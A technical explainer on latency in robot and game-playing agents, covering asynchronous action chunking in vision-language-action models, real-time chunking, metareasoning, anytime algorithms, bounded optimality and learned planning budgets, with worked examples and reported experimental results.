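Most vision-language-action models learn by imitating people, though reinforcement learning can refine them afterwards. They usually produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one computation. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 produces 50 actions at a time, one for each 20-millisecond frame, so a chunk covers one second. The robot typically carries out about half of a chunk before switching to a new one. In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps following the old chunk while the model computes the next.

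Suppose the camera takes a picture at frame 0, when the old chunk has 25 actions left, and the model takes six frames to compute a new chunk. The new chunk starts from the moment of the picture, so it contains an action for every frame from 0 to 49.

| Frames | Old chunk | New chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Committed: the robot carries these actions out while the model computes | Stale: these actions arrive too late to use |
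| 6 to 24 | Still available | Can replace the old actions |
| 25 to 49 | Empty | The only actions available |

The camera takes its next picture at frame 25, and the robot follows the current chunk until frame 30, when a new chunk is ready. The picture it relies on is 120 milliseconds old in frame 6 and 600 milliseconds old in frame 30. If someone moves a cup just after the picture at frame 0, the robot first responds in frame 31. In general, with n frames between pictures and a delay of d frames, the robot takes between d and n + d frames to respond to a change.

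Continuous motion by itself removes the pauses but doesn't make the information any fresher. A stop-and-go robot that carries out 25 actions per picture acts on pictures that are just as old. *VLALagBench* (2026), a set of tests of how latency affects these models, uses this fact to distinguish the harm done by pauses from the harm done by outdated pictures. Pauses were the main problem when robots let go of objects or moved objects with joints, such as drawers. Both tasks improved under a form of asynchronous execution whose pictures were on average as old as before. Outdated pictures did more harm when robots grasped objects or set them down. More frequent computation could help with these tasks if inference was short enough, but at 200 milliseconds neither form of asynchronous execution consistently brought the success rate back to its level without latency.

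Switching from one chunk to the next is also risky, because the model computes each chunk afresh and may choose a different plan. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a robot whose old chunk leads over an obstacle and whose new chunk leads under it. Both plans are good, but changing from one to the other halfway requires a violent acceleration. Averaging them, a common remedy called temporal ensembling, can steer the robot into the obstacle.

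### Fixing the committed actions and filling in the rest

Black, Galliker and Levine's method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It works with models that create a chunk by refining random numbers in a few steps, much as image generators create pictures. Image generators can also fill in a missing part of a picture to fit the rest, which is called inpainting. Real-time chunking similarly keeps the committed actions fixed and fills in the rest of the new chunk to fit them.

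After each refinement step, the method estimates what the finished chunk will look like, compares it with the old chunk, and pushes it towards the old actions. The push has full weight in the committed frames, 0 to 5 in the example, and none from frame 25 on, where the old chunk is empty. For a frame i in between, the weight is

wᵢ = cᵢ (e^cᵢ − 1) / (e − 1), with cᵢ = (25 − i) / 20.

This gives 0.88 in frame 6, 0.19 in frame 15 and 0.001 in frame 24. The new chunk therefore starts close to the old plan and can depart from it more and more freely. When Black and colleagues applied the push only to the committed frames, it was sometimes too weak to prevent a change of strategy, especially if the delay was short.

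The method has to know the delay before it starts, so it assumes the longest of the last ten. It also limits how long the delay can be. With L actions in a chunk,

d ≤ n ≤ L − d.

The lower limit exists because the model must finish one computation before starting the next, and the upper limit exists because the old chunk must last until the new one arrives. Together, these limits mean the delay can be at most half a chunk, or half a second for π0.5.

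Black, Galliker and Levine tested the method with π0.5 on two-armed robots performing six tasks: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a pile of laundry, and moving dishes into a sink. They ran 480 episodes, which took 28 hours of robot time. The total delay was about 109 milliseconds on a fixed robot and 139 on a mobile one, and in some episodes they added another 100 or 200 milliseconds. They scored each method by the share of the task it completed per unit of time.

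Real-time chunking scored the same at every delay, while the stop-and-go robot got steadily worse as the delay grew. Real-time chunking's lead was statistically significant with the added delays but not without them. Temporal ensembling failed completely once the delay grew by 100 milliseconds, because the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking also made faster progress than stop-and-go control even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. It had a large advantage in lighting the candle, the one task that allowed no second attempt.

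Computing the push raised the model's inference time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, about one extra frame of delay. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) avoid this extra computation by training the model to continue a chunk. For each training example, they pick a random delay, give the model that many actions from the start of the recorded movement, and train it to produce only the rest. On the robot, the model receives the committed actions instead of recorded ones.

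The trained version is a form of state augmentation, whereas the original method imposes the committed actions on a model that was not trained to use them.

In simulation, the trained version did better at delays of two frames or more, and its lead grew with the delay. It did very slightly worse at delays of zero and one. On physical robots that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, it reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. The two versions succeeded about equally often and took about equally long, and both were faster than stop-and-go control. But the designer has to choose the range of delays before training (here, up to 10 frames, or 200 milliseconds), whereas the original method can adapt to any delay up to half a chunk.

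Other researchers object to how real-time chunking holds the model to its earlier plan. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, argue that because the original version acts from outside the policy, the robot can still switch strategies for no good reason. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the method may produce a narrower range of actions than the original model if people's movements in the recordings depended on what they had done earlier.

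Making the motion continuous between chunks also doesn't correct for an outdated camera image. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists this as a separate failure, alongside the mismatch at the handover and the inability of committed actions to adapt. One remedy it covers, VLASH, gives the model the old image together with the joint positions that the arm will have when the new chunk begins. These positions are fairly easy to predict because the committed actions largely determine them, but those actions can't be used to predict where a person will put a cup. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts the image as well. Another remedy is a small, fast network that adjusts each action to the latest observation.

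A further problem for models that generate actions one token at a time is that the delay varies with the number of tokens. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies*, commit the robot to 400 milliseconds of actions at a time and restrict the model's choice of tokens so that it always finishes a valid chunk within that limit. The model uses spare time to generate several candidates and picks the one it rates most probable. In simulation and on a physical arm, this method outperformed a comparable model, π0, run with real-time chunking.

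### Recomputing when the scene changes

The methods so far recompute on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. In *React When You Need To*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trigger an early recomputation when the scene changes in a way that matters. Otherwise, the robot carries out as much of each chunk as it can before recomputing, 45 of 50 actions at 30 frames per second, and carries out the last five while the model computes the next chunk. Up to 15 times a second, a detector compares the current camera image with the one used to compute the current chunk. If the difference matters, the model starts computing a new chunk at once, and the robot blends it into the old one.

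It is hard to tell which differences between the two images matter, because some, such as a shadow, don't change the right movement. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the detector on people's behaviour. For each task, they recorded 40 demonstrations in an undisturbed scene and 160 in which something changed. They trained π0.5 on only the undisturbed demonstrations, then measured how far its predicted actions differed from what people did in all 200. A large difference suggests that the person changed course because of something that happened after the picture was taken. The detector learned to predict this difference from the two images. It triggers a new computation when two scores in a row are higher than 90% of the scores from undisturbed scenes.

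The robot arm was tested in three settings, with 20 trials in each. In two of them, it had to pick up a cube and carry it past a person's hand to a plate. The hand stayed still in one setting and kept moving into the arm's path in the other. In the third setting, the arm had to put an object on a plate that a person kept pulling away. The fixed schedules in the table start a new computation 5 or 45 frames after the previous one ends.

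| Method | Still hand | Moving hand | Moving plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Fixed schedule, 45 frames | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Fixed schedule, 5 frames | 30% | 15% | 60% |
| Real-time chunking | 0% | 15% | 40% |
| Event-triggered | 100% | 100% | 85% |

When the hand was still, the short schedule did badly because frequent handovers disturbed the gripper's fine movements, and its tip pushed the cube away instead of picking it up. The long schedule picked up every cube but always hit the hand when it moved. The event-triggered robot used long stretches for the grasp and short ones near the hand. In one trial, a person pushed the plate at 6.2 seconds and the arm began to follow at 6.4.

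The zero for real-time chunking is harder to interpret. According to the paper's settings, it recomputed every 28 frames, about as often as a fixed schedule that recomputed every 30. The fixed schedule picked up every cube in the still scene but never avoided the moving hand, while real-time chunking avoided the hand in 95% of attempts but failed at nearly every grasp. The small difference in frequency can't explain such different results, and the failed grasps fit poorly with real-time chunking's success at plugging in Ethernet cables. Other laboratories will have to repeat the comparison before it counts for much against real-time chunking.

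The detector needs recordings of the kinds of change it should notice, and it cannot run while the model computes because the two share a processor. Twenty trials are also few for a robot that works near people. An arm that touched the hand in one trial out of ten would still have a 12% chance of completing all 20 without contact.

### Modules with their own clocks

*Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming framework for robots that have to plan as well as move, such as one searching a kitchen for pepper. The parts of such a robot work at very different speeds. In the paper's main example, cameras deliver 30 images a second, π0.5 produces about two action chunks a second, and a controller sends 200 commands a second to the motors, so each chunk has to supply at least 100 commands. A slower vision-language model plans the task and runs only when another module requests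 a new plan.

In many robot programs, a module's input depends on which message arrives first. In *Retriever*, the programmer specifies when each module runs and what it reads from each of the others, such as the latest value or everything from the last 0.3 seconds. A module that runs at 0.50 seconds reads only what the others had finished by then. The programmer also decides what happens when a module is late. The next module can reuse the old value for a limited time, treat the value as missing, or switch to a safe fallback. With a log of the inputs, the timing and any random choices, an engineer can replay a run exactly and find which outdated value caused a collision.

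Plans also come in chunks, each with up to five skills such as opening a drawer. The planner works on the next plan while the robot carries out a skill, and a monitoring module decides when to switch. If the plan A, B, C, D, E arrives while the robot is carrying out skill C, the robot finishes C and continues with D. Each plan includes the robot's estimate of the situation when planning began, and the monitor discards the plan if that estimate no longer fits. Like an action chunk, a plan therefore has committed, stale and replaceable parts, but on a scale of seconds instead of milliseconds.

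Zhao and colleagues had a two-armed robot search four closed drawers for a spice and season food with it. The robot completed 73% of the task on average, compared with 63% when its planner chose only one skill at a time. When the task was to take objects out of a shopping bag, the figures were 100% and 93%. Performance on the spice task fell much further without the module that predicts a skill's progress, which the robot uses to tell when to switch skills. It got stuck after about the first skill and completed 12.5% of the task. π0.5 without planning, memory or monitoring completed none of it.

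### Long chunks, short chunks and stopping

The main setting a designer has to choose is n, the number of frames between pictures. *SAVE-WAM* (2026) points out that longer chunks leave more time to compute the next movements during the current ones and spread that computation over more actions, but the robot relies on old observations for longer. Some systems set n indirectly. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the small model SmolVLA requests a new chunk when the unused share of the current one falls below a threshold. A threshold of zero gives stop-and-go control, and a higher one makes the robot less likely to run out of actions.

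The robot can take up to n + d frames to respond, which limits how large n can be. If a hand can enter the arm's path half a second before contact, a robot running at 30 frames per second has 15 frames to respond. With a delay of d = 5 frames, n can be at most 10. Using Wu and colleagues' short schedule, where n is 10, the robot avoided the moving hand in 90% of attempts but picked up only 15% of the cubes in the same setting, so a single value of n may not suit the whole task.

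Recomputing less often harms performance more than committing to more actions does. When Lee, Park and colleagues varied both in simulation, performance depended mainly on how often the policy recomputed. Frequent computation is more useful with a method that keeps chunks consistent. In Black, Galliker and Levine's simulations, real-time chunking always improved as the number of steps between computations (n) fell, whereas simply switching to each new chunk did not always do so. On one processor, n can't be smaller than the number of steps a computation takes (d), though running staggered copies of the model could get round that limit.

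When a robot performs badly, engineers can use its log to identify the problem. Jerks at the handover appear as acceleration spikes when the robot changes chunks, and they persist when nothing in the scene moves. A robot that acts on an outdated scene moves smoothly but reaches for where the object used to be, and it mostly recovers when the object stays still. A robot that stops or repeats its last action at regular intervals is running out of actions. To distinguish these problems, the log has to record when the camera took the picture used to choose each action. The delay should be measured from the camera to the motor command, as it is in *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026). Timing only the model would have missed 42 of the 139 milliseconds of delay on Physical Intelligence's mobile robot.

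Stopping to compute is still the better choice if the scene won't change in the meantime, the robot can hold its position safely, and a mistake would be worse than a pause. A robot using stop-and-go control picked up every cube in Wu and colleagues' tests, and Xiao and colleagues' physical robot grasped more reliably with stop-and-go control than with concurrent control. A robot can't stop to compute if it would fall over or if it is in the path of something that won't stop. Physical Intelligence, which developed real-time chunking to get rid of pauses, still expects future robots to pause at times to "think harder". A robot can also use both methods in one task, such as stopping to line up its gripper with a cube and then computing while it carries the cube past someone's hand.

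## Deciding how long to think when thinking takes time

A robot that pauses to think has to decide when to stop. The decision hardly matters if the environment waits, because more computation usually improves the answer and uses little besides electricity. But when the environment keeps moving, the situation in which the robot will use the answer changes while it computes. Computing for longer therefore has consequences in the world, and the robot has to choose it as it chooses its other actions. Researchers call making this choice metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.

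### One frame or four

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.70 if it thinks for one frame and 0.90 if it thinks for four. In every frame there is also a chance h that the opportunity disappears before the agent can act. Its overall chances of success are

0.70 (1 − h) after one frame, and 0.90 (1 − h)⁴ after four.

| Chance h of losing the opportunity, per frame | Think for one frame | Think for four frames |
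|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 0.02 | 0.686 | 0.830 |
| 0.08 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| 0.20 | 0.560 | 0.369 |

Thinking for one frame and thinking for four are equally good when (1 − h)³ = 0.70/0.90, or h ≈ 0.08. The agent should think for four frames if h is lower than that and for one frame if it is higher.

An agent that meets both kinds of situation does worse with any fixed planning budget than with one it adjusts to the situation. If h is 0.02 half the time and 0.20 the other half, the agent succeeds 62.3% of the time when it always thinks for one frame and 59.9% when it always thinks for four. It succeeds 69.5% of the time if it can tell the situations apart and choose how long to think in each.

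The right choice also depends on the processor. If a faster chip finishes the four-frame computation in two frames, that computation succeeds with probability 0.90 (1 − h)², and the break-even point rises to about 0.22. At h = 0.20 the agent should then choose the longer computation (0.576, against 0.560 for the shorter one), even though the environment is the same.

### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

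An agent can freely choose how long to think only if its algorithm has an answer ready whenever it stops. Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term "anytime algorithms" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* for procedures that return an answer whenever they are interrupted, and a better one the longer they run. In their example, someone behind a partition places objects on a conveyor belt at irregular intervals, and a robot has to classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. A classifier that always needs three seconds is useless when the robot has two, and its answer is no better when the robot has ten. An anytime classifier can make a rough guess in two seconds and a more careful one in ten.

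Dean and Boddy describe such an algorithm by its performance profile, a curve of answer quality against running time. If several objects are on the belt, the robot can use these curves to divide its processor time between them. For curves with diminishing returns, the robot can find the best schedule by working backwards from the last deadline, giving each slice of time to the object whose answer would improve most. Suppose one object reaches the end of the belt in two seconds and another in six. The last four seconds can only go to the second object. Any more time would then improve its answer only a little, so most of the first two seconds should go to the first object.

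The schedule takes the deadlines as given and assumes that thinking longer about an object never makes the response worse. *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) extended the approach to a mobile robot that has to plan its own path.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the same idea to single steps of a search. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the cost of the time it takes:

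value of computation = E[utility of the action chosen afterwards] − E[utility of the action chosen now] − cost of time.

A computation that can't change the agent's choice is worth nothing, however much information it would provide. For example, a chess player who can already tell which move is best gains nothing by working out exactly how good it is.

Calculating this value exactly would mean considering every further computation that might follow. Russell and Wefald therefore evaluated each step as if it were the last before the agent acted. They showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general, but their Othello-playing program still beat a standard search that scored positions the same way, while examining fewer positions.

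The four-frame example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the probability of success stays at 0.70 through the third frame and jumps to 0.90 in the fourth. At h = 0.02, thinking for a second frame adds a 2% risk and no gain, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts after the first frame. It succeeds 68.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% if it had thought for all four frames. If the probability rose evenly from frame to frame, the same agent would keep thinking through the fourth.

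Delay can also hurt one plan more than another. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019) consider a traveller whose plan includes a bus. The plan is useful only if the traveller finishes making it in time to get to the stop, so minutes spent comparing taxis may rule out the bus.

### An agent as a program on a machine

Definitions of an agent usually describe it as a mapping from observations to actions. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, keep the mapping but add the machinery that has to produce it. An agent function f assigns an action to every possible history of observations. A program l on a machine M produces one such function, which they write Agent(l, M). In each time step the machine carries out a limited number of instructions, updates the program's memory and outputs an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision, this is a default action. The functions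 that a given machine can produce are

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that runs on M }.

This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because the agent must produce the right action at the right time step. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would eventually find the best move. But on an ordinary computer under tournament rules, its time would run out first, so the agent function it produces is one that never makes a move.

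When thinking takes time, the action that follows an observation may respond to a much earlier one, so a policy π(a | s) no longer describes the agent completely. The agent's action in state s depends on whether it is starting a search or finishing one it began in another state. Adding the unfinished computation to the state completes the description, much as state augmentation adds pending actions. The same program on a faster chip is also a different agent, so a claim about how well a program acts is incomplete unless it includes the hardware.

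Russell and Subramanian's standard for a good agent takes the machine as fixed. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the environments E, then a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M.

Bounded optimality requires only the best program the machine can run. It is always achievable because some program must be the best, unlike perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant, however long it takes to find.

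They work out the best program for a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. The machine has several decision procedures, each with a run time t and a quality q. If the time until the next letter is known, the best program is the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second of run time lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct. If the next letter arrives at a random time, running several procedures in sequence can be better, because the machine can use the best result so far when the letter arrives.

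In one of their examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and the three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The most accurate procedure on its own is worth only 0.21, because the deadline comes first 70% of the time. The middle one on its own is worth 0.25, and running the quick one before it makes no difference. If the quick procedure took one second instead of two, running it first would raise the value to 0.30. These results assume that every procedure works from the first image of the letter and that the letter stays the same, whereas a robot near a moving hand can't count on its surroundings staying the same.

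### Letting the agent choose its own delay

Muppidi and colleagues apply these ideas to reinforcement learning. In their variable-delay formulation, the agent chooses how many frames each decision takes, a number that fixed-delay formulations treat as given. They define the agent as a procedure that runs in time and must output an action in every frame, whatever else it is computing.

Their agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search in the style of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggests actions and estimates how good a position is, and the search uses it to simulate many possible futures. Each simulation follows actions that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried, then uses the result to update the estimates along its path. At the end, the agent takes the action the search tried most often. More simulations generally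 give better actions, so the search is an anytime algorithm.

The game also has to be controlled while the search runs, so a reflex policy chooses actions using the same network without search. This takes about 2 milliseconds, in games where a frame lasts 111 milliseconds.

Muppidi and colleagues combine the two into "budgeted options". An option with a budget of k frames plays k − 1 reflex actions while the search runs, then plays the action the search has found. The agent can choose k from 1 to 4, and the search runs 32 simulations per frame. With k = 4, the agent plays reflex actions in the first three frames, completes 128 simulations, and plays the planned action in the fourth. The search first simulates the same three reflex actions, so it looks for the best action in the state the game will have reached when the planned action is played.

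A small network called the gating policy chooses k. Its inputs are the game's current state, the features that the planner's network has extracted from that state, and the planner's value estimate. Because decisions are k frames apart, the problem of choosing k is a semi-Markov decision process.

The researchers first train the planner, then freeze it and train the gate with PPO. They had to change PPO's calculations to discount by γᵏ instead of γ after each decision. Without that change, four frames would count as one in the discount, and long searches would look better than they are. (Muppidi and colleagues write that the error would favour short budgets, but with positive rewards it works the other way.)

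The reward includes no penalty for thinking. If a ghost catches Pac-Man while the search is running, the agent loses points, and the gate learns from those losses which situations leave time to think.

### Results in five games

In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game continues during the search. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays the same during the search, but each simulation uses one unit of the player's clock. When the clock runs out, the reflex policy plays the rest of the game. In these two games, the gate also receives the remaining time as input. Its budgets range from 2 to 128 simulations in Hex and from 16 to 96 in Go. The table compares the gate with the best fixed budget in each game, over 100 episodes. The figures for Hex and Go are expected match scores, where 0.5 is an even result.

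| Game | Best fixed budget | Score with that budget | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every budget averages 32 simulations per frame, so the gate won because of when it ran its long searches. In Hex and Go, it also beat rules of thumb for managing the clock, such as spending most of the time in the middle of the game.

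In Tetris, the gate chose one frame of thinking almost only when the board was nearly empty and any reasonable placement would do. It chose two or four frames on crowded boards and never chose three, although three was the best fixed budget. A fixed budget of three frames is a compromise between situations that need more thinking and those that need less, so an agent that can distinguish them doesn't need it. In Snake, the gate mostly chose to act immediately, but it was four times as likely to choose three frames of thinking just after the snake had eaten and grown.

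In Tetris and Snake, the gate planned deeply when the state was dangerous or constrained, which is how Muppidi and colleagues summarize its behavior overall. In Pac-Man it did the opposite, reacting at once when a ghost was close and planning for four frames when the nearest ghost was far away. The example with h accounts for both patterns, because a crowded Tetris board increases what the agent can gain from a better action, and a nearby ghost increases what it can lose by waiting.

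Results in the clock games depend heavily on what happens when time runs out. In a version of Speed Hex where players lost immediately if they ran out of time, the gate won more easily because it could play cautiously while opponents with large budgets used up their clocks.

### The test on two processors

Muppidi and colleagues trained the gate in a simulator that paused during each search and then played the reflex actions that the delay would have required. To test whether this simulated real delay well, they ran the game on one graphics processor and the search on another, without retraining anything. They tested Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake on three NVIDIA processors (the H100, the A100 and the slower A40) at 8 to 12 frames per second. At 9 frames per second, scores on all three processors stayed close to those in simulation.

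How often the Tetris agent misses its deadlines depends on its hardware. On an H100, it missed 0.014% of them at every frame rate. On an A40, it missed 0.046% at 8 frames per second and 51% at 12, so at the higher speed the same program no longer behaved like the agent the researchers trained.

In Pac-Man at 12 frames per second, the agent missed 4% of deadlines on the H100, 13% on the A40 and 30% on the A100. Muppidi and colleagues blame a small number of unusually slow searches, but these can't explain all the misses, since at least 95% of searches finished within the time allowed for a four-frame budget. Searches with shorter budgets have earlier deadlines and probably account for many of the misses.

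The agent also had a perfect simulator of the game, which a robot would lack, and its search used the simulator to work out where three reflex actions would lead. Muppidi and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a learned model, but an error in that model would make the agent plan for a state it never reaches.

Freezing the planner is another limitation, because the gate can choose how long the planner runs but can't improve it. In Tetris with a fixed two-frame budget, a planner trained with no extra delay scored 85.0, and one trained for exactly that budget scored 11.4. The researchers leave training the planner and the gate together to later work. They also set the available budgets by hand, and the gate commits to a whole budget in advance. If a ghost turns a corner in the second of four frames, the reflex policy can dodge it, but the gate can't stop the search early, even though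 tree search would already have an answer.

### The regress

Deciding how long to think also takes time, and an agent could spend more time deciding whether that decision is worth making. In the earlier example, where h was 0.02 or 0.20, choosing the right budget raised the success rate from 62.3% to 69.5%. If making the choice takes one frame, the success rate falls to 63.1%, which removes almost all of the benefit. If it takes two frames, the rate falls to 57.8%, and the agent would do better to act after one frame every time.

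Dean and Boddy avoid the problem by treating the time spent on scheduling as negligible, which is reasonable for a robot with a few objects to classify and a simple rule for dividing its time. Russell and Subramanian show why this doesn't work in general. Finding the best sequence of computations for a decision is often harder than making the decision, so an agent that always looked for that sequence first would be slower than one that just thought the problem through.

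One way to avoid an endless regress of reasoning about how long to reason is to optimise the whole program instead of each decision. A program might contain a crude rule such as "search for four frames unless something is close". The rule will sometimes be wrong, but the program can still be the best one for its machine, because any program that checked the rule more carefully would lose more time than it saved. The comparison between programs includes all the time they spend on metareasoning, so a further level of reasoning would have nothing left to optimise.

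Someone still has to find the best program, but can do so before the agent starts running, when a delay doesn't make it miss opportunities. Even then, the search may be hopeless because there are so many possible programs. Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, and they don't identify the best one for chess.

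Training a gating policy is a practical version of the same idea. The gate decides in one pass through a small network, which takes orders of magnitude less computation than a search. The agent always runs the gate without first deciding whether to, which stops the regress in practice, though it doesn't prove that the agent uses its time as well as its machine allows. Training the gate beforehand takes much longer, at first about two weeks for Muppidi and colleagues, and about six hours once they had optimised their code. Because the gate relies on what it learned in training, it may choose a poor thinking time in situations unlike those it trained on.

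### Fees for thinking and costs the environment imposes

Many systems discourage long computations by subtracting a penalty from the reward. This is simpler than letting the environment move, but it can lead to different behaviour. With a penalty of c per frame, the agent in the first example compares 0.70 − c with 0.90 − 4c, and should think longer if c is below about 0.067. If success is worth ten times as much, this limit also rises tenfold, so the agent should think longer about important decisions. If thinking instead risks losing the opportunity, the break-even point stays at h = 0.08 regardless of the reward, because a larger reward also means a larger potential loss. A penalty also stays the same whether or not a ghost is nearby, unless the designer makes it vary.

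*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents with a penalty of this kind. In each turn, the model can either act immediately or first write a plan, which it keeps for later turns. Its reward is the game's reward minus a penalty for each token of the plan. The paper lists three drawbacks of planning: the tokens used, the time that passes, and the erratic behaviour that comes from changing plans too often. In the experiments, the delay has almost no effect because both environments pause while the model writes.

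More planning still wasn't always better. In their first tests, an untrained model with 70 billion parameters did best when it planned every few steps, both in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in finding a route through a partly hidden network. When it planned at every step, it retraced its path more often, apparently because each new plan could overturn the last. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (Moerland, Deichler and colleagues, 2020) had similarly found that agents that plan while they learn do best with an amount of planning between none and exhaustive search.

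When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on 1,024 example games in which a larger model planned at varying intervals, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The small model slightly outperformed the untrained large one (0.387 against 0.379) and wrote 85% fewer tokens. Without the example games, a model that could plan learned less well than one that couldn't. Raising the penalty for planning made the agents plan less without lowering their scores much.

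These agents learned when a plan helps enough to justify the tokens it uses. They couldn't learn that planning next to a zombie is more dangerous than planning in a shelter, because the game paused while they planned. Paglieri and colleagues expect the task reward to reflect that danger in an environment that doesn't pause, but they didn't test this. AgileThinker, a language-model agent that reasons slowly and reacts quickly at the same time, was built for environments that don't pause.

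*Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) lets the penalty for thinking depend on where the agent is. It adds a "plan for a fixed time" action to the decision problem. Like any other action, this one carries a penalty and may change the state. An underwater robot that stops to plan may drift with the current, and a robot in a damaged nuclear plant absorbs radiation at a rate that depends on where it stands. A learned controller receives the state of the environment and a summary of the planner's progress, and chooses between planning further and carrying out the next action of the current plan.

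In a simulated radioactive area, the controller planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation, and did most of its planning there. In the example Budd and colleagues show, it then planned only once more on a route of 80 steps. They measured how far each method's total cost exceeded the lowest possible cost if planning added none. An earlier method that looks only one planning step ahead had 2.4 times the new controller's excess, because it couldn't account for planning soon adding less cost. A method that did all its planning at the start had 2.9 times the new controller's excess.

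In a second test, an obstacle might block the nearer of two finish lines on a racetrack. The controller first made a simple plan to reach the nearer line, and planned the harder route to the other line only if it found the way blocked. The method that looks one step ahead had 37% more excess cost than the controller, and the method that planned only at the start had 30% more.

Budd and colleagues' robot does nothing else while it plans, whereas Muppidi and colleagues' agent keeps playing by reflex. Both methods need an accurate model of the environment and many practice problems. The robot's controller also can't make the planner send the robot somewhere good for thinking. If the only spot without radiation lies off the route, the robot will never visit it, because the planner looks for the most efficient route to the goal and doesn't account for stops to plan.

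*Planning Time to Think* (Cserna, Ruml and Frank, 2017) gives the planner that knowledge in a simpler form. Its algorithm, Slo'RTS, plans the next action while carrying out the current one, so a slower action leaves more time to plan. The paper compares this to a driver who slows down on a motorway to study the map before a crucial exit. Ordinary search algorithms can't choose a slower action to gain planning time, because when they find two ways to reach the same place, they keep only the faster one.

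Slo'RTS estimates how much it might learn about the next choice during each action. Suppose one exit will certainly take 10 minutes, and another will take either 8 or 14 with equal probability. A driver who has to choose now should take the first. With time to find out how long the second will take, the driver can take it only if it takes 8 minutes, for an average of 9 minutes overall. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than a minute to the trip. If both exits would certainly take 10 minutes, more thinking would not improve the choice, and Slo'RTS would choose the faster action.

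On simulated road maps where a missed exit could not be undone, Slo'RTS slowed down before the exits and reached its goal sooner than a standard algorithm that always drove at full speed. Its choices are optimal only if its estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate. It also considers only the next decision, so it wouldn't slow down now to prepare for an exit further along the road. The test maps contained no other traffic. On a real motorway, slowing down changes what the drivers behind do, which may give the algorithm more to plan for.

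## Learning while the environment keeps moving

Learning, like planning, takes time away from acting, because an agent that learns as it runs has to update its estimates. In most algorithms, the agent observes, chooses an action, learns from the previous step and only then acts. This order does no harm if the environment waits, but when the environment keeps moving, the update delays the agent's response to each observation.

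### Acting first and learning afterwards

Travnik and colleagues fix this by moving one line of a standard algorithm. SARSA takes its name from the five things it learns from: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. After choosing a first action A in state S, it repeats this loop:

```
take action A
observe reward R and new state S′
choose action A′ for S′, using Q
Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]
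S ← S′, A ← A′
```

The agent chooses A′ in the third line but doesn't take it until the update is complete and the loop starts again. Reactive SARSA takes its first action before the loop begins, then repeats:

```
observe reward R and new state S′
choose action A′ for S′, using Q
take action A′
Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]
S ← S′, A ← A′
```

The first line reads the result of the action already under way. The second chooses the next action, and the third carries it out at once. The fourth moves the estimate for the previous state and action a fraction α of the way towards the value that the Bellman equation gives. This update uses A′ but not its result, so it can run after A′ has begun. The last line makes the new state and action the current ones.

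In a turn-based environment, the two algorithms learn the same policy. Both choose their first two actions from the initial estimates, before any learning has happened. Both then make the same update from the same experience and use the updated estimates to choose the third action. Every later step follows the same pattern. The environment doesn't change during the update, so acting before or after the update makes no difference.

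Reordering the loop doesn't shorten it, and the agent still can't observe anything while it learns. If an update takes L seconds and an emergency begins at a random moment during one, the reactive and standard agents both notice it after L/2 seconds on average. The reactive agent acts at once, but the standard agent first completes another update, so it acts an average of 1.5L seconds after the emergency begins. With 500-millisecond updates, the average reaction times are 250 milliseconds for the reactive agent and 750 for the standard one.

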